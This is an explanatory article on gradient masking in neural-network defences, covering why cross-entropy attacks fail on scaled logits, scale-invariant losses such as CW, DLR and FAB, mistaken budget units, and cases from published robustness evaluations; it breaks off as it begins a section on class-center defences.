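# Gradient masking, shuffled class centers, and how to tell real robustness from false robustness in neural network defences

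## What is gradient masking, and why does it make a weak network look robust?

Gradient masking occurs when a neural network has adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that it gets wrong, but its gradients do not help an attacker find them. Researchers mostly measure robustness by attacking the network, and the most common attacks follow gradients. If the gradients are useless, these attacks fail, just as they would against a robust network. The problem is relevant to every proposed defence, including those that train a network to gather each class around a fixed point called a class center.

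### Classifiers and the attacks on them

An image classifier takes an image x, a long list of pixel values, and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to zₖ for k classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Training also needs a measure of how wrong the prediction is, usually the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. This loss is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of L with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce L. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient of L with respect to the image's pixels, and adjusts the pixels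 to increase L.

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed by a small amount so that the network misclassifies it. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, in a stated norm and units. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers often set ε to 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget.

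A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, so they can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker works only from the network's outputs, or from a substitute network.

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of the full permitted size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the true label, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient: +1, −1 or 0. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and returns to the allowed budget after each:

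x′ₜ₊₁ = Π( x′ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x′ₜ, y)) )

The projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the edge of the permitted range. Aleksander Madry and colleagues used PGD for defence as well as attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), they used adversarial training, which trains a network on the perturbed images that the attack produces and chooses weights that minimise the worst loss an attacker can cause.

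### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can find only adversarial examples that exist, and it may miss some. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and further attacks can lower the measurement but not raise it.

A one-dimensional case shows how large the gap can be. Take an input with a single pixel, two classes and a budget of 0.031. Let δ be the change to the pixel. Suppose that the loss is 0.01 wherever |δ| is at most 0.02, and that beyond this point it climbs steeply:

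L(δ) = 0.01 + 500 · (|δ| − 0.02)

With two classes, the network misclassifies an input when the true class's probability drops below one half, which happens when the loss exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The loss reaches that value at |δ| ≈ 0.0214, so every change of size between 0.0214 and 0.031 is an adversarial example within the budget. PGD started at δ = 0 finds none of them. The slope there is zero, so its sign is also zero, and δ never changes, however many steps the attack takes. The evaluator therefore counts the input as robust. If the attack had started from a random point in the budget, about a third of the starts would have landed on the steep part of the curve and succeeded, so the result for the same network depends on where the attack starts.

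A robust network might have the same flat stretch around the input, but beyond it the loss stays below 0.69 all the way to the edge of the budget. An attack that never leaves the flat stretch cannot reveal this difference. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

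### What counts as masking

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues coined the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Their simplest example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest stored example. Its output stays constant until a different stored example becomes the closest, so an attacker has no slope to follow.

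Hiding the gradient leaves the weakness in place, as Papernot and colleagues showed by attacking a target network through a substitute. Their attacker queries the target, trains the substitute on the answers, computes adversarial examples on the substitute and tries them on the target. In one experiment, they trained the target on FGSM examples of size 0.15 and then attacked it at size 0.4. FGSM with the target's own gradients succeeded 43% of the time, while examples from the substitute succeeded 71% of the time, although the attacker knew far less about the target. When they trained and attacked at size 0.3, both rates fell to about 1%. That looks more like real resistance, though FGSM is a weak attack and one with many steps might have done better.

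A gradient can be useless without being zero. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) also treats gradients as masked when they point the wrong way or are too noisy to follow. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) defines masking as a local gradient that does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Under that definition, masking is a matter of degree. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also treats it that way and proposes metrics in place of a yes-or-no verdict.

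### Masking by accident and by design

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for defences whose design necessarily masks the gradient, for example by putting a non-differentiable step in front of the network. In other networks, the masking arises unintentionally during training.

Adversarial training can produce gradient masking. The procedure lowers the loss on the examples the attack finds, either by making the network classify hard examples correctly or by making the attack find easy ones. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports an example of the second on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks was not robust to ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ attacks, yet it reached a lower training loss against gradient-based versions of those attacks than networks trained specifically to resist them.

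The random seed can determine whether a network looks more robust than it is. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), training runs on CIFAR-100 differed only in their seed, but some scored far higher under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients.

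Gradient masking can also appear when a network is trained for a purpose other than robustness. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, studied a training method that protects personal data by clipping the weight gradients and adding noise to them. On one of their two architectures, high noise combined with a loose clipping bound made PGD's success rate plateau below 100% after about ten steps. The other architecture showed no plateau. Earlier researchers had interpreted similar plateaus as a gain in robustness.

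### Shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients

Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients by what goes wrong with them, and they pair each fault with a way round it.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that shows which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. The encoding changes only when a value crosses a threshold, so the derivative is zero everywhere else. The inventors reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the network's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, a technique they call backward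 pass differentiable approximation. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and to 30% with it. Adversarial training without the encoding reached about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool.

Rounding also masks gradients. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this in quantised networks, which store weights and activations in a few bits to save memory. The derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can compute the perturbation on a full-precision copy and transfer it to the quantised network.

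Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at test time. One ICLR defence resized each image to a random side length between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. A gradient computed for one placement may be wrong for the next. The designers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation, and reduced accuracy to 0%.

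Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations. The chain rule multiplies one derivative per step. A hundred steps with a derivative of 0.5 each shrink the gradient by a factor of about 10³⁰, while a hundred steps at 1.5 enlarge it by about 4 × 10¹⁷. PixelDefend ran into this because it cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it, which amounts to an extremely deep network. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy and thought an attack through the whole pipeline impractical. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient of the cleaning step and left 9%. (Depth is not the only cause: very large logits can shrink the gradient to nothing in a shallow network too.)

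### The defences of ICLR 2018

These examples come from a survey by Athalye and colleagues of the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that argued for white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The survey's new attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, each under the threat model its designers had chosen.

| Approach | Gradient problem | Accuracy left |
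|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations (cropping, compression, rebuilding from patches) | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detection by distance to neighbours) | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (dropping neurons at random) | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
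| Defense-GAN (cleaning with a different generative model) | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | 15% |

The rows cannot be ranked because their data sets and budgets differ, and the figures leave out the adversarial training that some designers added. Local intrinsic dimensionality was also an odd fit, because its inventors proposed it for studying and detecting adversarial examples, not as a defence. Still, both methods without obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not overturn their published claims.

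That pattern has largely held. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and Zhang and colleagues write that empirical defences not based on adversarial training have all been broken. Zhang and colleagues attacked a 2024 defence that combined random noise, several image resolutions and votes from intermediate layers. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% under AutoAttack but 11% under an attack adapted to the defence.

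### Recent cases

Gradient masking can occur even in a network with no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to decide whether a bubble on a ballot paper was filled in or blank. They attacked one of them, a ResNet-20, with a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The network scored 100% at every budget they tried, up to 255/255. At that budget an attacker can turn any image into any other, so the score could not have reflected real robustness. The logits were so far apart that the softmax output rounded to exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradient of the cross-entropy loss zero. When the researchers replaced that loss with a difference of logits, the score fell to 50% at 64/255 and 0% at 255/255.

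At 8/255 the same network still scored 100% under the better attack, so it was hard to fool at small budgets and masking had hidden little there. Masking hid much more in a second ResNet-20, whose training data included ambiguous marks. This network scored 65% under the cross-entropy attack at a budget of 16/255, but 0% under the logit-based attack at just 4/255. An election official who relied on the cross-entropy attack would have approved a classifier that an almost invisible change could fool every time.

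Faulty attack software can also make a weak network look robust. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it step by step. Computing exact gradients through all those steps takes a lot of memory, so attackers had used approximations or recomputed the steps piecemeal. In *DiffBreak* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found errors in every earlier implementation they examined. In some, a rounding discrepancy could make the forward and backward computations call the model at slightly different time steps. With the errors fixed, standard attacks did markedly better, and robust accuracy dropped below 17.19%. That figure also reflects a stricter scoring rule, which counts an attack as successful if any one of several random purifications leads to a misclassification, so it doesn't show the effect of the gradient errors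 alone.

The same mistake also occurs in privacy research. Some defences try to stop an attacker from reconstructing training images from a trained network by altering the gradients that the reconstruction depends on. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers had tested such defences with fixed attacks and taken the attacks' failure as evidence of privacy. After simple changes, the attacks recovered substantially more of the training data.

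## How can the scale of inputs or logits create false robustness?

A network predicts the class with the largest logit. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no prediction, so it neither creates nor removes adversarial examples. It does change the cross-entropy loss and its gradient. If the logits are large enough, the gradient becomes too small for the computer to store, and PGD stops changing the input. The network then scores well against PGD but is no harder to fool.

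### The gradient of the cross-entropy loss

For an image x with true class y, the loss in terms of the logits is

L = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

An attacker needs the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. The first term contributes −∇ₓz_y. The logarithm contributes the gradient of every logit, weighted by that class's probability. Together they give

∇ₓL = Σᵢ (pᵢ − tᵢ) ∇ₓzᵢ

where the target tᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Because the probabilities add up to one, p_y − 1 equals minus the sum of the other probabilities. The gradient is therefore also

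∇ₓL = Σ(i ≠ y) pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y)

Each term ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y) is the direction in which the logit of wrong class i rises fastest relative to that of the true class, which is what an attacker is looking for. The formula multiplies this term by pᵢ, the probability the network assigns to class i. When the network assigns nearly all the probability to the true class, every pᵢ is close to zero, and so is the gradient.

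Now multiply all the logits by a factor a. The gradient becomes

a · Σ(i ≠ y) pᵢ(a) ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y)

where pᵢ(a) is the probability after scaling. With two classes and a margin m (the true class's logit minus the largest other logit), the wrong class has probability 1/(1 + exp(a·m)), which is close to exp(−a·m) once a·m is well above 1. The factor a in front grows only in proportion, so the exponential soon dominates. For a margin of 5:

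| Factor a | a × margin | Probability of the wrong class | Multiplier on the useful direction | Stored in 32 bits as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 100 | 500 | 7.1 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 7.1 × 10⁻²¹⁶ | 0 |

For inputs near the decision boundary, however, scaling up the network can increase the multiplier. With a margin of 0.1, raising a from 1 to 10 increases it from 0.48 to 2.7. PGD can therefore still fool a scaled-up network on these inputs while failing on the rest. The measured robust accuracy may then be a believable 60% or 80% instead of a suspicious 100%.

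### When the computer stores zero

The smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent at full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. It can represent numbers down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ with fewer accurate digits, although some hardware settings replace these with zero. The wrong class's probability falls below full precision when a·m reaches about 87, and it rounds to zero under any setting at about 104. For a margin of 5, these limits correspond to factors of about 17 and 21. In half precision, sometimes used to speed up training, the probability reaches zero at a·m ≈ 17. In 64-bit arithmetic the limit is about 745, so even the probability in the last row of the table would not round to zero.

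Rounding distorts the gradient before this point. Software usually computes the true class's share of the gradient as p_y − 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once a·m exceeds about 17, so this share becomes zero. The gradient still directs the attack to raise the wrong classes' logits, but no longer to lower the true class's logit. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies underflow (a number too small to store) and rounding as key reasons why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness.

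Mahmood and colleagues tested ballot classifiers on two similar-looking artificial marks, both randomly generated to fall close to the border between filled and blank. For one mark, a ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8. The wrong class's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computation returned 0, and the gradient was also zero. For the other mark, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1, the probability was about 10⁻¹⁶, and the gradient was nonzero. PyTorch's default settings can make such errors more common because they run convolutions on recent NVIDIA chips in a format with only 10 bits of precision after the leading digit instead of 23. Turning that format off slows training about tenfold, and the zeros still occur in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

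### Why PGD ignores a small gradient but stops at zero

PGD under the ℓ∞ norm uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of 10⁻²¹ moves a pixel as far as an entry of 5, but an entry of exactly zero doesn't move it.

Mahmood and colleagues observed both behaviours in a small network with three convolutional layers, trained only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles. They attacked 500 bubbles of each kind. For the blank bubbles, the network gave the wrong class an average probability of about 10⁻²¹, but none had a zero gradient at the first step. For the filled bubbles, that probability and all 500 gradients were zero.

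A random starting point may not help, because if the margin is large everywhere within the budget, the gradient is zero there too. Even when the first step succeeds, a later step can reach a point where the gradient is zero.

With more than two classes, scaling the logits can also change the gradient's direction before it makes the gradient vanish. Suppose one wrong class has a logit 5 below that of the true class, and another has a logit 6 below. At a = 1, the closer wrong class gets 2.7 times as much weight in the gradient as the other, and at a = 10 it gets about 22,000 times as much. Large logits therefore make the attack concentrate on the closest wrong class, while very small logits make it push towards all the wrong classes about equally.

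### Dividing the logits

If an attack fails because of the scale of the logits, dividing them by a constant should make the attack work again. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031 on 1,000 test images, with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 and 1000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness, without changing any of the network's decisions.

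Their results on the full test set show how much the scale inflated the measured robustness. The network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy was 78.94%, and it was the same at each of three step sizes, with or without momentum, and with an automatically chosen step size. The identical scores suggest that the attack was not moving at all on most images. AutoAttack, the set of attacks that the same paper introduced, reduced accuracy to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so the inflated PGD figure had not misled them.

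The effect was larger in a ResNet-110 that Pang and colleagues had proposed as a defence. Its training pulls each class towards a fixed center, and the length of the center vectors helps to set the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, attacked it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
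|---|---|---|
| PGD, original logits | ε/10 | 90.2% |
| PGD, original logits | ε/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD, logits divided by 1,000,000 | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD, logits divided by 1,000,000 | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB, original logits | none needed | 0.3% |

Pang and colleagues had warned that cross-entropy was unsuitable for attacking this network, and they reported 31.4% using PGD with their own loss, which was still far too high. The table also shows that PGD remains imperfect after rescaling. When the logits are divided by a million, the softmax gives each of the ten classes a probability of about one tenth, so the attack pushes towards all nine wrong classes at once. This may partly explain why PGD still missed some adversarial examples found by FAB, an attack that is unaffected by scale.

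### Overconfident and underconfident language classifiers

The same problem occurs in networks that classify text. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, worked with a quantity called the temperature, T, which divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.01 is the same as a factor a of 100. They took a DeBERTa model trained to tell positive from negative film reviews and changed only its temperature after training. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%, but its accuracy under attack changed:

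| Attack | Normal model | Overconfident | Underconfident | Trained with gradient normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE (swaps words) | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.2% | 33.7% |
| TextFooler (swaps words) | 17.8% | 54.4% | 21.0% | 47.2% |
| PWWS (swaps words) | 20.4% | 59.3% | 25.2% | 53.0% |
| DeepWordBug (changes letters) | 20.1% | 65.6% | 32.2% | 59.1% |

Black-box text attacks often try changes to the input and measure how the predicted probability responds. If the probability stays at 99.98% whatever the attacker tries, the attacker can't tell which changes are promising. Large logits can therefore also defeat black-box attacks that rely on probabilities. The failure of a black-box attack is weak evidence against masking unless the attack uses the logits or only the predicted label.

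Very small logits also created false robustness. The underconfident model gave its top class an average probability of 50.00007%, so changing the input altered only the last few decimals. The apparent gains in robustness were smaller, but they still came from a change that did not affect the model's decisions. An evaluator should therefore try several divisors for the logits instead of assuming that a larger one is better.

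The results in the last column of the table come from training, without any deliberate change of temperature. Raina and colleagues noticed that a recent form of adversarial training produced extremely confident models, and traced this to a step that normalises the gradient. When they added that step to ordinary training, average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.96%, and the model appeared two to three times as robust against three of the four attacks. Recalibrating the models removed most of the apparent gain, and setting the temperature to favour the attacker eliminated nearly all of it.

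Models trained at an unusual temperature need the same check. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that a high temperature during training makes image classifiers far more robust to gradient-based untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class. Dividing the logits by 50 during training can lead the network to make them about 50 times larger. If an attacker then uses the ordinary softmax, without the division, the gradient may vanish.

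The restriction to untargeted attacks also fits this explanation. A targeted attack aims at one wrong class t and lowers −log p_t. The gradient of this loss is Σᵢ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓz_t. When the network assigns nearly all the probability to the true class y, that is almost exactly ∇ₓ(z_y − z_t), which isn't multiplied by a tiny probability. Large logits therefore stall the untargeted attack but leave the targeted one with a full-sized gradient. This doesn't prove that the reported robustness is false. Raina and colleagues also trained at higher temperatures and, after identifying the illusion and correcting for it, found some improvement that they consider genuine.

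### Losses that do not depend on scale

Instead of rescaling the logits, an attacker can replace the cross-entropy loss. The simplest alternative, which Carlini and Wagner introduced, is the difference between the largest wrong logit and the true one:

CW(x, y) = max(i ≠ y) zᵢ − z_y

This loss is the negative of the margin, so it is positive exactly when the network makes a mistake. Multiplying the logits by *a* multiplies the loss and its gradient by *a*. Because the loss has no exponential, its gradient never vanishes as the cross-entropy gradient does, and a sign-based attack takes the same steps at any ordinary scale. An extreme value of *a* could still cause numerical overflow or underflow.

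Croce and Hein removed this remaining dependence with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max(i ≠ y) zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ is the largest logit and z₍₃₎ the third largest. If someone multiplies every logit by a and adds a constant b, b cancels in each difference and a cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. For logits of 9, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, the DLR is −(9 − 4)/(9 − 1) = −0.625. For logits of 900, 400 and 100, it is −500/800, which is also −0.625. The loss is the same function of the image in both cases, so its gradient is the same too.

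For a correctly classified image with at least three classes, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. The attack can increase it by closing the gap between the logits of the true class and the runner-up while keeping the third class's logit lower. Because of the denominator, concentrating on one rival class increases the loss more, and this is usually the quickest way to change the decision.

Croce and Hein tested their PGD variant with an automatic step size on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Average robust accuracy under this attack was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the CW loss and 48.53% with DLR. A few failures were much larger than these averages suggest. In a wider test, attacks with cross-entropy left robust accuracy up to 89 percentage points higher than the best attack on the same network did, while the gap for a targeted version of DLR was never more than 12 points.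 The largest gap with cross-entropy was on the center-based ResNet-110.

DLR is not the best loss for every network. On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, PGD with DLR left accuracy between 44% and 57%, depending on the step size, while PGD with the CW loss left it between 40% and 42%. Cross-entropy also has an advantage against defences that make random choices, because it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class after the first mistake, whereas an adversarial example that only just crosses the decision boundary may fail the next time the network runs.

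Yu and colleagues criticise DLR and the CW loss for ignoring most of the logits. They build on an earlier loss, MIFPE, which keeps cross-entropy but first divides the logits by the gap between the top two. This makes the gap 1 however large the original logits were, so the wrong classes keep a usable share of the probability. The software treats the original gap as a constant when it computes the gradient.

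The rescaled margin of 1 had been chosen by trial and error. Yu and colleagues calculate the margin t that minimises the worst-case rounding error relative to the gradient. With two classes, this means maximising t/(1 + exp(t)), which peaks at 0.278 when t ≈ 1.28. Since t = 1 already gives 0.269, there is little to gain. With ten classes and nine equally close rivals, the best t is about 2.1, and the useful part of the gradient is about 43% larger than at t = 1. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, MIFPE with the calculated t was a stronger attack than cross-entropy, CW, DLR and the original MIFPE.

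### Why two classes break the DLR loss

The DLR formula needs a third-largest logit, but a network that sorts ballot bubbles into filled and blank has only two logits. Substituting the second-largest logit doesn't work because the numerator and denominator would then be identical for any correctly classified image, so the loss would always be −1 and its gradient would be zero.

No cleverer formula of the same kind can avoid this. With two logits, a loss that ignores added constants can depend only on the difference z₁ − z₂. If it also ignores scale, it can depend only on the sign of that difference, which is the predicted class. Such a loss is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, so it gives PGD nothing to follow. (MIFPE escapes because it holds the gap constant while computing the gradient.)

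Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator of DLR, which is the CW loss. It is no longer independent of scale, but it avoids the exponential, and that was enough. The networks in the following table had trained on ambiguous marks as well as clear ones, and each pair of figures gives the robust accuracy under cross-entropy and under the modified DLR:

| Network | Budget 8/255 | Budget 32/255 | Budget 255/255 |
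|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Small convolutional network | 83% / 82% | 50% / 0% | 50% / 0% |
| VGG-16 | 100% / 100% | 2% / 2% | 45% / 0% |
| ResNet-20 | 30% / 0% | 65% / 0% | 64% / 0% |
| CaiT (a vision transformer) | 100% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 0% / 0% |

The scores under the two losses agree for the support vector machine and the transformer but differ for the convolutional networks. With cross-entropy, the ResNet-20's score rises with the budget, from 17% at 4/255 to 65% at 32/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 32/255. VGG-16 shows the same fault, but its two scores are almost identical up to 32/255 and separate only at very large budgets, so a comparison at one ordinary budget would not have revealed a problem with the network or the attack.

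### An attack that does not depend on scale

The attack called FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, does not maximise a loss. It estimates where the decision boundary lies and moves there. Near the current image, it treats each logit as a linear function of the pixels. For each wrong class l and true class c, the estimated distance to the boundary between them is

|z_l − z_c| / ‖∇ₓz_l − ∇ₓz_c‖

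FAB finds the class boundary nearest the current image and projects both that image and the original onto it. It then moves to a point between the two projections and slightly beyond the boundary. After finding an adversarial example, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and repeats these steps to find a smaller change. Because FAB minimises the size of the change, one run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every perturbation budget.

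FAB's distance formula makes the attack independent of the scale of the logits. If the difference between two logits is 5 and the norm of its gradient is 100, the estimated distance is 5/100, or 0.05. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 gives 5,000/100,000, which is still 0.05. Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all the logits by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the adversarial example FAB returns. The argument also holds for two classes, since FAB uses the ratio to choose how far to move and never differentiates it.

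An attack that doesn't depend on scale, such as FAB, can still fail for other reasons. One defence in Croce and Hein's tests, by Xiao and colleagues, makes the network's output jump as the input changes, so the gradient is a poor guide to the output even a short distance away. FAB left the defence's accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on clean images. An attack that uses only the network's outputs reduced it to 20.44%.

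### From the scale of the input to the scale of the logits

A defence can enlarge the logits without touching the last layer, by amplifying the input. Consider a network made of linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and suppose that it has no biases, the constants that a layer normally adds. Multiplying the input of a linear layer by a positive number s multiplies its output by s. The same is true of a ReLU, since max(0, s·u) = s·max(0, u). The factor passes through every layer, and the result is

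f(s·x) = s · f(x)

An amplifier in front of such a network therefore has the same effect as multiplying the logits. With a margin of 5 and s = 25, the scaled margin is 125, and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Any perturbation δ that changed the prediction before still changes it, because f(s·(x + δ)) = s · f(x + δ).

Most real networks have biases, so the rule holds only approximately for them, and amplifying the input can also change some predictions. Layers that normalise their input may remove the factor altogether. A network trained on amplified images may also learn smaller weights and produce logits of the usual size. An evaluator should therefore check the logits directly instead of inferring their scale from the preprocessing.

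### Budgets in the wrong units

Scaling the input can inflate a robustness score even when the gradients are good. Many image pipelines divide each pixel value by the standard deviation of the data set, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10, so they effectively multiply the input by s = 4. If the attack code applies the budget to the scaled image, a change of 8/255 there corresponds to a change of only 2/255 in the original pixels. Even if the attack works correctly, it tests the model against changes only a quarter as large as the report states.

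In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation budgets. One adversarially trained network kept 62% robust accuracy at 1/255, 32% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255. An evaluator who doubled the pixel values but still allowed 8/255 would therefore report 32% instead of the correct 8%. With a factor of eight, they would report 62%, and this network would move from last place to first among the four trained for robustness.

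Neither dividing the logits nor using a black-box attack with the same wrong budget can correct this mistake, because the gradient isn't the cause. The evaluator has to convert the final adversarial image back to ordinary pixel values and measure the largest change. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget, as Risse and colleagues recommend, also helps distinguish a wrong unit from a masked gradient. A wrong unit stretches the curve sideways by the factor s, but the curve still falls to zero at a large enough budget. With masked gradients, the curve may level off or even rise.

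### When scaling really changes the problem

Sometimes the scaled images are the data set itself, and the attacker must perturb them directly. If they have twice the contrast of the original images and the budget remains 8/255, the classes are further apart relative to the changes the attacker can make. A network can then be more robust on the new images without masking its gradients. For this reason, Risse and colleagues argue that a budget is large or small only in relation to the data set.

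Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, prove that changing the input distribution can affect robustness without making the ordinary classification task harder. In their example, images are spread evenly over all possible pixel values, and the class depends on whether the first pixel is above one half. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can fool a perfect classifier on a share 2ε of the images. An invertible rearrangement of the images then makes the class depend on the sum of all d pixels. A perfect classifier still exists, but the attacker can now fool it on at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) of the images. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, the share rises from about 6% to at least 92%.

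They also tested scaling directly on MNIST. They pulled every pixel towards mid-grey with the formula α(x − 0.5) + 0.5, trained new networks adversarially on the result, and attacked them at a budget of 0.3. They chose values of α so that the original digits and a pure black-and-white version, once scaled, would have the same average distance between classes as a smoothed version.

| Distance between classes | Smoothed digits | Original digits, shrunk | Black-and-white digits, shrunk |
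|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% (α = 0.970) | 98.6% (α = 0.821) |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% (α = 0.955) | 98.6% (α = 0.809) |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% (α = 0.932) | 98.5% (α = 0.790) |

Within each of the shrunk versions, robust accuracy hardly depended on the factor. It differed much more between versions, even though the distances between classes were equal. Ding and colleagues conclude that distance between classes can't fully explain robustness. The experiment covers only mild shrinking, so it doesn't show that scale is harmless. In black-and-white digits shrunk by a factor α, black and white pixels are α apart. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can't make them meet at α = 0.79. At α = 0.6 or below, the same attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square, and no classifier could do better than guessing.

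Stretching had a much greater effect on CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues pushed pixel values away from mid-grey. In one version, a pixel of 0.6 became about 0.91 and a pixel of 0.4 became about 0.09. Networks trained adversarially on these images reached 79.7% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.2% on the original images. Clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%.

The same operation would be a poor defence if a network applied it to incoming photographs, because the attacker would change the photograph before it was stretched. Raising a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 is well within a budget of 8/255, and the stretching would turn it into a jump from 0.19 to 0.81. The higher score is therefore real only if the evaluation applies its budget to the images the attacker can alter.

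## What are class centers, and how robust are defences built on them?

A class center is a point towards which training moves all the examples of one class. It usually lies in feature space, whose coordinates are the numbers a network computes just before it predicts a class. For example, a ResNet-32 turns the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image into 64 numbers, called the image's feature vector. Let v(x) be the feature vector of image x and μᵢ the center of class i. In the simplest design, the network predicts the class whose center is closest to v(x).

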